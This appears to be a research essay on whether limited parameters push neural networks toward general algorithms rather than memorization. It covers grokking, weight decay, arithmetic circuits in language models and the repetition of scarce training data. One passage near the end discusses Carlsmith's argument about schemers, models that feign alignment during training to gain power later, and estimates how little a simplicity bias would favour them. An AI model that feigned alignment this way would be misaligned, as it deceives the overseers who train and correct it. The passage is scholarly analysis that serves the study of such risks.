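These results suggest that the switch came from having enough evidence, not from running out of room. With perfectly precise numbers, the polygon could hold any number of suitable examples. Jermyn warns that this explanation may be incomplete, since the results lined up less closely in networks with more dimensions.

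The general solution was also poor, because the network learned five features and ignored the other 9,995. When Jermyn included one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example in place of one of the five general features.

### Memorizing tasks or solving them

A clearer case of a network learning a general method comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They gave small transformers prompts containing pairs of inputs and outputs. Each input x was a list of eight random numbers, and the output was

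y = w · x + noise,

where w was a hidden list of eight numbers that stayed the same throughout the prompt. The network had to predict each output from the earlier pairs. Each w counts as one task. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks for training, then tested the networks on tasks from outside that set.

There are two ideal ways to do this. The memorizing method keeps a table of all the training tasks and gives each one a weight proportional to

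exp(−(its total squared error on the pairs so far) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. It then predicts with the weighted average of the tasks. The general method, ridge regression, works out w directly from the pairs:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs so far, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task is a single slope, the table contains slopes of 0.5 and 2, and the true slope is 1.2. The memorizing method will settle on 0.5, the nearer of the two, however many pairs it gets. Ridge regression will approach 1.2 as it gets more pairs. On the training tasks, though, the memorizing method has the lower loss, because its estimates are based only on the tasks that can occur there.

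Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorizing method. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The main network, with eight layers, had a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training brought it closer to the memorizing method below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it, even though the memorizing method would still have given a lower training loss there.

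Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was only using a blurred table of its training tasks. Such a table could arise if the network couldn't store so many tasks precisely, and it might happen to work on new ones. They blurred the memorizing method by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better. So this result differs from Enoch and Dohmatob's model of word pairs, in which a shortage of parameters produced only a blurred table.

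It is less clear that a shortage of storage caused the switch. The main network's layers have about 1.6 million parameters, which can hold 5.7 million bits at the illustrative capacity. A table of 32,768 tasks contains about 262,000 numbers, and because the outputs are noisy, there is little point in storing them very precisely. At five bits each, the table would take 1.3 million bits, less than a quarter of what the layers can hold.

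But using the table is harder than storing it. The network would have to compare the prompt with tens of thousands of tasks at once, and its MLP layers have only about 4,100 neurons, so it may have been short of computation.

Experiments on network size gave mixed results. A network with an eighth as many parameters in its layers as the main one had a threshold about eight times lower, and making this smaller network wider or deeper raised its threshold. Both results fit a limit set by size. But widening the main network did not change its threshold, so size had apparently stopped mattering at that scale. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold without removing any parameters, although the networks also performed worse.

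### The trade-off between loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such switches without assuming a hard limit on storage. It covers the regression task and two others. In one of the others, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the colour of the next ball. The memorizing method is to store the urns used in training and work out which one the balls probably came from. The general method is to count the colours so far, which works for any urn.

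The team treats training as a contest between the two methods. The table predicts the training data better, but training is biased towards simpler solutions and the table is more complex. The balance after t training steps is

η = c · t^(1−a) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_table^b − K_rule^b).

Here ΔL is how much lower the table's loss is on the training data, and K_table and K_rule are the description lengths of the two methods. The team estimated these by running the program and data for each method through ordinary compression software. The constants a, b and c are fitted. The exponent 1 − a is below 1 because each further step of training adds less evidence than the one before. The network's predictions are then a mixture, with the table's share given by

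σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5, c is 1, ΔL is 1, and the whole complexity term is 100. Then η = √t − 100. After 2,500 steps, η is −50 and the network relies almost entirely on counting. After 9,604 steps, η is −2 and the table's share is 12%. After 10,404 steps, η is 2 and the share is 88%. So the network learns the general method early, then switches to the table fairly suddenly.

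The next table shows how the switching time changes with more urns or a wider network. It assumes that with four times as many urns, the network's lookup table takes up four times as much room and has half the advantage, since a large enough collection of urns resembles urns in general.

| Case | Complexity term | ΔL | Steps until the methods are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original urns | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
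| Same urns, wider network | 50 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Four times as many urns | 400 | 0.5 | 640,000 |

With enough urns, the switch from the general method to memorizing the urns takes so long that it never happens in practice. A network can therefore seem to have learned the general method permanently, even though it would have memorized the urns with more training.

With only three fitted constants for each setting, the formula closely predicted the behaviour of trained networks, explaining 97% of the variation on average in the regression task. The time networks took to switch also grew faster than the number of urns. Seeing the switch required training for up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and up to 10 million with 512, compared with 100,000 or fewer for smaller numbers.

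A table of 512 urns with eight colours contains about 4,100 numbers, while a single layer of these networks has about 49,000 weights. The networks also eventually memorized the urns, so they must have had room for the table from the start. Lack of room therefore can't be why they started with the general method.

Size still mattered, since networks with wider MLP layers memorized more. The formula represents this with a smaller b, which means a lower penalty on complexity. On this account, having fewer parameters increases the penalty on memorizing well before the network is full. That supports a weaker form of the compression argument, in which a smaller network keeps using the general method for longer.

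With very many tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks in the urn task still drifted slowly towards the table, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that further training only brought their networks closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues trained one set of networks four times as long and saw no change in the threshold, but no finite run can rule out a later switch.

The formula also assumes the bias towards simple solutions instead of explaining it. The team acknowledges that the length of a compressed program may be a poor guide to how hard a method is for a transformer to implement. In all three tasks, the network effectively had only two options, a complete table or a complete general method, whereas language offers many in between.

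### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test because a short, exact algorithm exists. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such an algorithm in four models, including Llama 3 8B. That model's training text held over a thousand times more information than its weights could store, so if a shortage of storage produces algorithms, we would expect to find one there.

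The researchers gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, to see which components affected the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to carry out most of the computation.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when both numbers were odd. No single neuron determines that the answer is 158, but many of them make it more likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic classification matched 91% of the important neurons to one of the patterns they had defined.

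They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Average accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, so a lack of these neurons didn't cause the errors. But together they gave the correct answer less support.

Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B also showed no sign of a sudden change from a table to an algorithm. The copies ran from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. Heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at step 23,000, and they developed gradually from there.

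The heuristics also don't look like the result of strong pressure to save space. There are about 500,000 additions with a total of at most 1,000. A table of their answers would take 5 million bits, or 1.4 million parameters at the illustrative capacity. The 3,200 neurons that matter most for addition in Llama 3 8B have about 39 million weights. Those neurons probably do other work too, so that figure overstates how many parameters addition uses, but the model hasn't obviously saved any by using heuristics instead of a table.

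In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three similar models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. The number's position repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, depending on the circle.

To add two numbers, a model adds their rotations, much as Nanda and colleagues' small transformer does for modular addition. For 37 + 48, the rotations on the circle with period 10 are 0.7 and 0.8 of a turn. They total 1.5 turns, so the last digit is 5. On the circle with period 100, the rotations are 0.37 and 0.48 of a turn, which puts the answer near 85. The straight line distinguishes 85 from 185.

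In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices together, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. In a test, a helix with only nine components replaced the model's real internal state for a number and kept about 86% of that state's effect on the answer. The helix worked less well for division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably also use something else for those tasks.

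These two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with period 2, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 could be reading the line and the largest circle. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* argues that such circular features are only part of the mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) similarly explains comparisons between measurements as a weighted combination of partial cues, but warns that its methods don't uniquely identify what the model computes.

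Neither account describes an exact algorithm. A program that added the rotations precisely would make no mistakes, but on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98% of the time and GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time.

### Why partial sharing may be enough

Anthropic's researchers found another mixture in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Some of its internal paths estimate how large the answer is, while others look up the last digit in what amounts to a stored table of digit pairs.

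This kind of sharing can save a lot of space. A complete table of sums for the numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and takes about 76,000 bits. Two smaller tables can replace it, and together they take about 2,400 bits. One gives the last digit of the sum and has 100 entries, which take about 330 bits. The other gives the sum's rough size, based on which group of five each number belongs to (0–4, 5–9 and so on). It has 20 × 20 entries, which take about 2,100 bits.

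For 36 + 59, the numbers lie in the groups 35–39 and 55–59, so the sum must be between 90 and 98. The last digits are 6 and 9, so the sum ends in 5 and must be 95. This works for every pair. The two small tables together take about 2,400 bits, which is 97% less than the full table, before counting the weights needed to combine them. A single complete algorithm could save at most the remaining 3%, so a shortage of parameters adds little further pressure to learn one.

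The regression task had no such halfway solution, because the researchers drew every task independently at random and the tasks had no parts in common. The network could either store them separately or learn a method that worked for all of them, which probably helps explain why it learned something so close to a single algorithm.

Language usually has many partial patterns, so a shortage of parameters seems more likely to produce shared fragments than one algorithm for each skill. Where the cases have nothing in common, as with random tokens or the founding years of universities, the shortage just causes more errors. Fragments leave errors too, but if the sums GPT-J gets wrong are rare in text, correcting them may not be worth the parameters.

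## Can training favour compact solutions when there is room to spare?

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 113. It had more than enough capacity to store the whole addition table, yet long after memorizing its training sums, it learned an algorithm that also solved sums it had not been trained on. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed improvement in 2021 and called it grokking.

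A shortage of storage can't explain grokking in a network with so much spare room. Researchers have proposed other pressures that could favour a compact solution, including a penalty on large weights, differences in learning speed, and a bias towards simple functions that exists before training starts.

### What happens during grokking

The network gives each possible answer c a score and picks the answer with the highest one. Nanda and colleagues found that, for inputs a and b, the score is roughly proportional to

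score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over the network's five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which makes a + b − c equal to 113. All five cosines are then 1, and the score is 5. For the wrong answer 45, the cosine at frequency 14 is 0.998, so that frequency alone barely separates 45 from 37. But the cosine at frequency 35 is −0.99, and the total comes to only 1.4. (In the real network, some frequencies count for more than others.)

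Once they knew the frequencies, the team could follow the algorithm as it developed. They deleted the five frequencies from the scores to see how much the network relied on the algorithm, and deleted everything else to see how well the algorithm worked alone. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training sums without using these frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the algorithm formed and the network relied on it more and more for the training sums, while the loss on other sums hardly changed. The loss on other sums dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized answers disappeared.

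The algorithm had been growing for thousands of passes before the improvement appeared. The sum of the squared weights fell as the algorithm formed, and fell sharply as the memorized answers disappeared. This suggests that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, was responsible. With weaker weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok.

### Why weight decay can favour the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay would remove the table and keep the algorithm. Their training objective is

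total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖, the weight norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. After a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, i.e. by raising the scores of the right answers. That usually takes larger weights, and the penalty pushes the other way.

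A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If a memorizing circuit and a general one both give the right answers on the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

Which one is more efficient depends on how many examples there are. Suppose that memorizing one answer, at a given level of confidence, adds s to the sum of squared weights, and that the rule costs G regardless of the number of examples. Memorizing D examples costs s · D, so the two costs are equal at

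D_crit = G/s.

If s is 1 and G is 1,000 (invented numbers), the table has the smaller penalty below 1,000 examples and the rule has the smaller penalty above that. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters in the network, or α, which multiplies both penalties equally.

Varma and colleagues checked this using the same modulus and layer sizes as Nanda and colleagues. They trained networks on random answers to get ones that only memorized. These networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given score when they had more examples. Networks that used only the general algorithm needed the same norm however many examples they had. The measurements varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the best memorizing circuits were more efficient than the general ones.

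Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorizing one. If both developed at the same speed, the more efficient circuit would dominate from the start and there would be no memorizing phase.

### Losing the rule again

The theory also predicts that a network which has learned the rule will go back to memorizing if it continues training on few enough examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks got every sum right, then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell from near 100% to near zero. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on that size, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the other modular arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tried.

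The change came at subsets of roughly 800 to 1,000 sums, where the networks ended up with middling accuracy. The answers to 1,000 sums contain about 6,800 bits, less than 1% of the network's illustrative capacity, so it had room for both the rule and the table. It lost the rule because, with so few examples, the table needed smaller weights.

If the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture and get only some new sums right. To look for this "semi-grokking", the team trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each. At least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums. Another run stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million passes, then jumped to 100%. The researchers think training had found a more efficient version of the algorithm.

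These experiments also show that the critical size varies. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 sums, while networks that had already learned the rule still had about 70% accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000. The researchers call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

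Other teams have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues regard this as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own and that weight decay adds to it.

### Whether memorizing or generalizing is faster

A smaller network might still be more likely to learn a rule if it memorizes more slowly. Yiding Song and Hanming Ye tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the possible pairs in modular division.

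With a modulus of 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 pairs, since division by zero isn't allowed. Half of them, 6,328, are used for training. Each answer is one of 115 tokens (113 numbers and two symbols), so memorizing it takes log₂ 115, or about 6.85 bits, and memorizing all the training answers takes about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye's networks stored 0.785 bits per parameter, so at that rate memorization should take about 55,000 parameters.

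If networks find the rule because they lack the storage to memorize, networks below this size should generalize and larger ones should be free to memorize. For several moduli, including 113, the smallest networks that got nearly every pair right had slightly fewer parameters than memorizing would need, so they must have found something more compact than the table. But networks with well over 55,000 parameters also generalized without memorizing first, and only even larger ones grokked.

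Song and Ye explain this by comparing two speeds. They measured how many passes a network needs to memorize the same amount of random data, and how many it needs to get 99% of unseen division problems right. For a modulus p and a network with N parameters, the results roughly followed

passes to memorize = 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

passes to generalize = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · N^(−1.11),

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the training answers would fill. For a modulus of 113, the formulas give:

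| Parameters | Capacity needed to memorize | Passes to memorize | Passes to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 50% | 7,000 | 240 |
| 240,000 | 23% | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 11% | 16 | 45 |

A network with 110,000 parameters has twice the capacity it needs to memorize the answers, but memorizing them would take about thirty times as long as learning to divide. A network with 500,000 parameters memorizes the answers first and learns to divide later (grokking). Song and Ye suggest that memorizing slows down as a network nears its capacity because examples that share parameters interfere with one another.

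They compared the predicted size, where the two times are equal, with the size at which grokking began in all ten of a network's random starts. Ranking ten prime moduli from 97 to 139 by either size gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.988. But the predicted size was typically about 48% too high. For a modulus of 113, correcting for this would put the start of grokking near 160,000 parameters, about three times the number needed to store the training answers.

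The formulas also imply that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorize first. Song and Ye still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199, so the formulas predicted the trend correctly but set the limit too low. The gap between predicted and actual sizes changed with the training settings and the task, and tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive. All of this work was on modular arithmetic, and nobody knows how to measure a language model's time to "generalize" in the same way.

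The results support a weaker version of the capacity argument. Having fewer parameters can favour the rule well before the network is full, as Wurgaft and colleagues also found in their urn experiments. But the networks that grokked also learned the rule, and their extra room only let them memorize first. According to the fitted formula, larger networks need fewer passes to learn the rule.

### A bias that exists before training

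In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied what networks compute before training. They considered the 2¹²⁸ functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers.

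The probability that random weights give a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two cancel out, and random weights are about as likely to give some function of complexity 20 as some function of complexity 120. If the probability fell even slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

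The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better than guessing on the test strings. The networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple, but not when it was complex. Starting from larger random weights, which weakens the bias, made them significantly worse at learning simple functions.

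The network has roughly 15,000 parameters and only 64 bits of answers to store, so a lack of room can't explain why it tends towards compact solutions. Size seems to matter little here, since calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar results. The researchers saw the same pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, although those were too large for the full calculation. They expect that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training method adds.

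Evan Hubinger went further in his 2019 post on inductive biases, arguing that larger models may generalize better partly because they find simpler solutions. He offered this as a reason why it still matters that mesa-optimizers are compressed policies, even as models keep getting larger. A network with just enough parameters to fit its data may have only one way to do so, which may not be simple. A larger network has many, so a bias towards simplicity can select among them. His evidence was double descent, in which test error falls again as a network grows past the size at which it can just fit its data.

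If Hubinger is right, training can favour compact solutions without any shortage of parameters, and a shortage might even hinder this. But double descent shows only that larger networks make better predictions. In the simple cases that researchers understand fully, larger networks do so because they find less extreme fits, and a less extreme fit doesn't always have a shorter description. Song and Ye's results on the order of learning are also evidence against Hubinger's view, because the larger networks memorized first.

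### Which kind of simplicity, and how much?

Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity bias are often vague about what "simple" means. He distinguishes the length of a program, in a language such as Python, that does the same thing as the network from the number of parameters the network uses. He also warns against calling a solution simple just because training is likely to produce it, which would make "training favours simple solutions" true by definition. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring complexity separately from probability.

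The modular-arithmetic experiments show that these notions can disagree with each other, and with low weight norm and fast learning. In Python, the rule for modular addition takes 72 bits, while a list of 1,000 answers takes about 6,800. Yet networks trained on fewer than 1,000 examples switched from the rule to the list, so the penalty on large weights favoured the solution with the much longer description. With more examples, the penalty favoured the rule, even though networks learned it more slowly than the list. In Song and Ye's experiments, the rule and the list stayed the same at every network size, but which one the network learned first changed with size.

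Even when a network learns the rule, it doesn't find the shortest version. In exact arithmetic, a single frequency would be enough, because only the right answer gives a cosine of exactly 1. But at frequency 14, the cosine for the right answer to 100 + 50 is less than 0.002 higher than the cosine for 45. Extra frequencies widen this gap, so the network can answer confidently without huge weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers, but all 56 in simpler networks without attention. Changing the training settings could also produce a different circuit.

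The choice of frequencies seems largely accidental. Varma and colleagues note that they are typically the ones that were strongest in the random starting weights, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how they emerge in two-layer networks as a kind of lottery.

Low weight norm and short description coincide in at least one toy network. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied networks with discrete weights and proved that each one corresponds to a formula made of ANDs joined by ORs, such as "(A and not B) or (B and C)". The network's smallest possible weight norm corresponds to the length of the shortest such formula. Weight decay therefore penalizes description length in these networks, and it improves generalization. In Abudy and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, penalizing squared weights led to longer descriptions.

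However, the description is short only in that language. For example, the rule that outputs yes if an odd number of seven inputs are on can be written in Python as `sum(x)%2`, but as a formula of this kind it needs 64 clauses of seven terms each. Mingard found that these networks can't learn functions with long formulas, and that they generalize badly on this rule.

Search has a similar problem in a transformer. A Python program can write a search step once and loop over it as often as needed. Within a single pass through a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so carrying out ten steps one after another takes ten copies of the step in different layers. Training also has to build each of those copies separately. A search procedure can therefore be very short as a program and still use many parameters. (A model that writes out its reasoning can reuse the same weights for each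 token it writes, which avoids some of this cost.)

Carlsmith also asks how much a simplicity bias could achieve. He focuses on schemers, models that pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, so training could pick the simplest of these goals, whereas an aligned model must have the specific goal its developers intended.

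He estimates how many parameters this could save. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent at least 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer would need to understand honesty anyway, so a simpler goal would save parameters only in specifying which concept is the goal. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so at one bit per parameter, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters.

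Under the refitted scaling law, adding 50 parameters to a trillion-parameter model would lower its loss by less than a trillionth of a nat per token. A simpler goal therefore has a negligible advantage if all it does is free parameters. A bias in the starting weights could still favour such a goal, because the bias doesn't depend on freeing parameters. Carlsmith points out that a strong enough bias of this kind would have odd results: if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal instead. He is sceptical that this would happen.

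### What weight decay does in language models

Developers also use weight decay in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that its main effect there is different from its effect in the grokking networks. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on web text, using nearly all of the text only once. Weight decay slightly lowered the final training loss. But even without it, the model's loss on new text was almost the same as its loss on training text, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent.

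Their explanation is that weight decay changes the learning rate. The optimizer that developers usually use moves each weight by an amount that depends little on the size of the gradient. If weight decay keeps the weights half as large as they would otherwise be, a step of the same size changes them twice as much in relative terms. The effective learning rate is therefore

η/‖w‖,

the ordinary learning rate divided by the weight norm. The team trained a model without weight decay but adjusted its learning rate to keep this ratio the same, and its loss followed almost exactly the same curve throughout training. This worked only with 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format common in pretraining, weight decay also kept the loss from suddenly blowing up.

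The same team's experiments on images suggest that a low weight norm doesn't guarantee good generalization, even when the data repeat many times. Networks trained at different learning rates ended up with the same weight norm and training loss, but different error rates on new images.

Weight decay was also much weaker in the language-model runs than in the grokking experiments. At every step, the usual form of weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. In Nanda and colleagues' network this fraction was 0.1%, so over 14,000 passes a weight that nothing reinforced would shrink by a factor of about a million. Over all 50,000 steps of D'Angelo and colleagues' language-model runs, such a weight would shrink to about a fifth of its size with a decay strength of 0.1, and to just under 1% with a strength of 0.3.

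The choice that leads to grokking also rarely arises in a language model. In modular addition, the table and the rule both give perfect answers on the training data, and there are few solutions in between. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in more realistic settings too, but there a model combines many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. None of them predicts the training text perfectly. The heuristics that language models use for arithmetic are probably intermediate circuits of this kind.

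D'Angelo and colleagues' result doesn't rule out an effect on particular behaviours, because they compared average loss and didn't examine which circuits the models learned. Two models can have the same average loss even if one stores answers that the other calculates. A model also sees recurring information many times in a single pass through the text, so a memorised table of that information and a rule for producing it could compete much as they do in modular addition.

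Varma and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and colleagues on small transformers that hint at such an effect. The networks first learned a general method, using examples in the prompt. Without weight decay, they later switched to answers stored in their weights, but with weight decay the general method remained strong. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this as well.

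Weight decay matters much more when a language model trains repeatedly on the same text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing weight decay severely worsened loss on new text when ordinary language models with 1 billion parameters were trained 96 times on the same 1 billion tokens.

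## Does repeating scarce data give models room to spare again?

Developers may soon have to train on the same text many times, because their computing power is growing faster than the supply of new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the compute-optimal rule, developers with four times the compute should train on twice as much text. If models keep growing and the text doesn't, the weights might eventually have room to store all of it.

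### How much text is there?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they reached a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

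They then judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without much loss of quality, and that repetition can increase the effective size of this text up to fivefold. Adjusting for both gives about 400 trillion tokens. This figure includes repeats, so it overstates the amount of distinct text.

The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens at the time and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The team's median estimate is that the stock will be used up in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The trend has roughly held so far, since it implies about 58 trillion tokens for 2026 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion, including images.

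Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that collections of mathematics, code and text in little-used languages are already often orders of magnitude smaller than what developers have the compute to train on.

### What is a repeated token worth?

One complete pass through a training set is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training for several epochs helps, but with diminishing returns. They described this with effective data, the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

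effective data = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. Effective data can't exceed U · (1 + R*), however many passes the model makes.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted R* to two sets of runs and got about 7.8 for their own and 23.8 for those of Muennighoff and colleagues. The table shows how much new text the repeated text would replace, measured in passes through the data.

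| Passes | Worth, if R* is 7.8 | Worth, if R* is 23.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 23 |

Four passes over the same text are therefore almost as good as four times as much new text. Villalobos and colleagues likewise summarize the same work as showing that repeating text and adding code can make up for having up to 75% less text.

Muennighoff and colleagues used the same kind of formula for parameters. They counted parameters as excess if they went beyond the compute-optimal size for the model's distinct text. Their constants imply that a model's effective size can't exceed 6.3 times that compute-optimal size, however many parameters are added.

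Lovelace and colleagues found that this limit came mostly from an error in the baseline. Muennighoff's team had taken the basic constants of their scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which used different software and text processing. The borrowed constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the team's own single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the better baseline, the limit rose from 6.3 times to over 3,000 times the compute-optimal size. This removes most of the evidence that extra parameters lose their value in the same way as repeated tokens, though the evidence about repeated tokens is still good.

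### When repetition starts to hurt

In the effective-data formula, another pass can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that repeats its text too often overfits, meaning that its loss on new text rises while its loss on the training text keeps falling. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty for overfitting to the usual law:

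L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · R^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ.

D is the total number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. With the fitted constants, doubling the number of repeats multiplies the penalty by 3.2, doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5, and doubling the distinct text cuts it by about 45%. This law explained 99% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for effective data.

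The next table applies the law to a model with 250 million parameters. All the numbers are in nats.

| Passes | Data term, 200 million tokens | Penalty | Total | Data term, 800 million tokens | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

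Whether it trains on 200 million or 800 million tokens, the model gets worse between 8 and 16 passes. But at the illustrative 2.6 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store all of the smaller set and less than half of the larger one. So a model can overfit without having room for its whole training set. The model only has to store enough detail about the training text to make its predictions on other text worse.

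Repetition is also uneven in practice, because developers mostly repeat their best text. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) compared two models with 850 million parameters. One was trained on the top 5% of its text about 16 times, and the other about 10 times. Their losses were similar early in training, but the model with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished worse. If a model with 7 billion parameters were trained on 425 billion tokens of the more repetitive mixture, the repeated part would contain about 21 billion distinct tokens. The model could store almost half of that part, but only a small fraction of 425 billion distinct tokens. So a model can come much closer to having room for its most repeated text than for its whole training set.

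### Two meanings of "overparameterized"

Papers on repeated data often call a model overparameterized if it is larger than the compute-optimal size for its distinct text, which is about one parameter for every 20 tokens. A model that is overparameterized in the sense of having room to store the text needs about one parameter for every 1.4 tokens on the illustrative values, or about 14 times as many. Repeating the text changes neither size, because a second copy of a page contains no new information.

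If the stock of distinct text were 300 trillion tokens, a round number within Villalobos and colleagues' range for the indexed web, the compute-optimal model would have 15 trillion parameters. Storing the text would take about 217 trillion parameters, 77 times as many as in Kimi K3, the largest open model. A model with 100 trillion parameters would be far too large to be compute-optimal, and it could overfit if it were trained on the text repeatedly, but it would still have room for less than half of the text.

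The storage figure depends heavily on how much information a token carries. At half a bit per token, the low estimate that leaves out most choices of wording, 42 trillion parameters would be enough. That is still almost three times the compute-optimal size.

Measured in compute, the gap is smaller than it sounds. Training a model with 217 trillion parameters for a single pass would take 14 times as much compute as the compute-optimal run on the same text, or about two years of growth at a factor of four a year. Four passes would take about three years of growth. But the finished model would also take 14 times as much compute to run.

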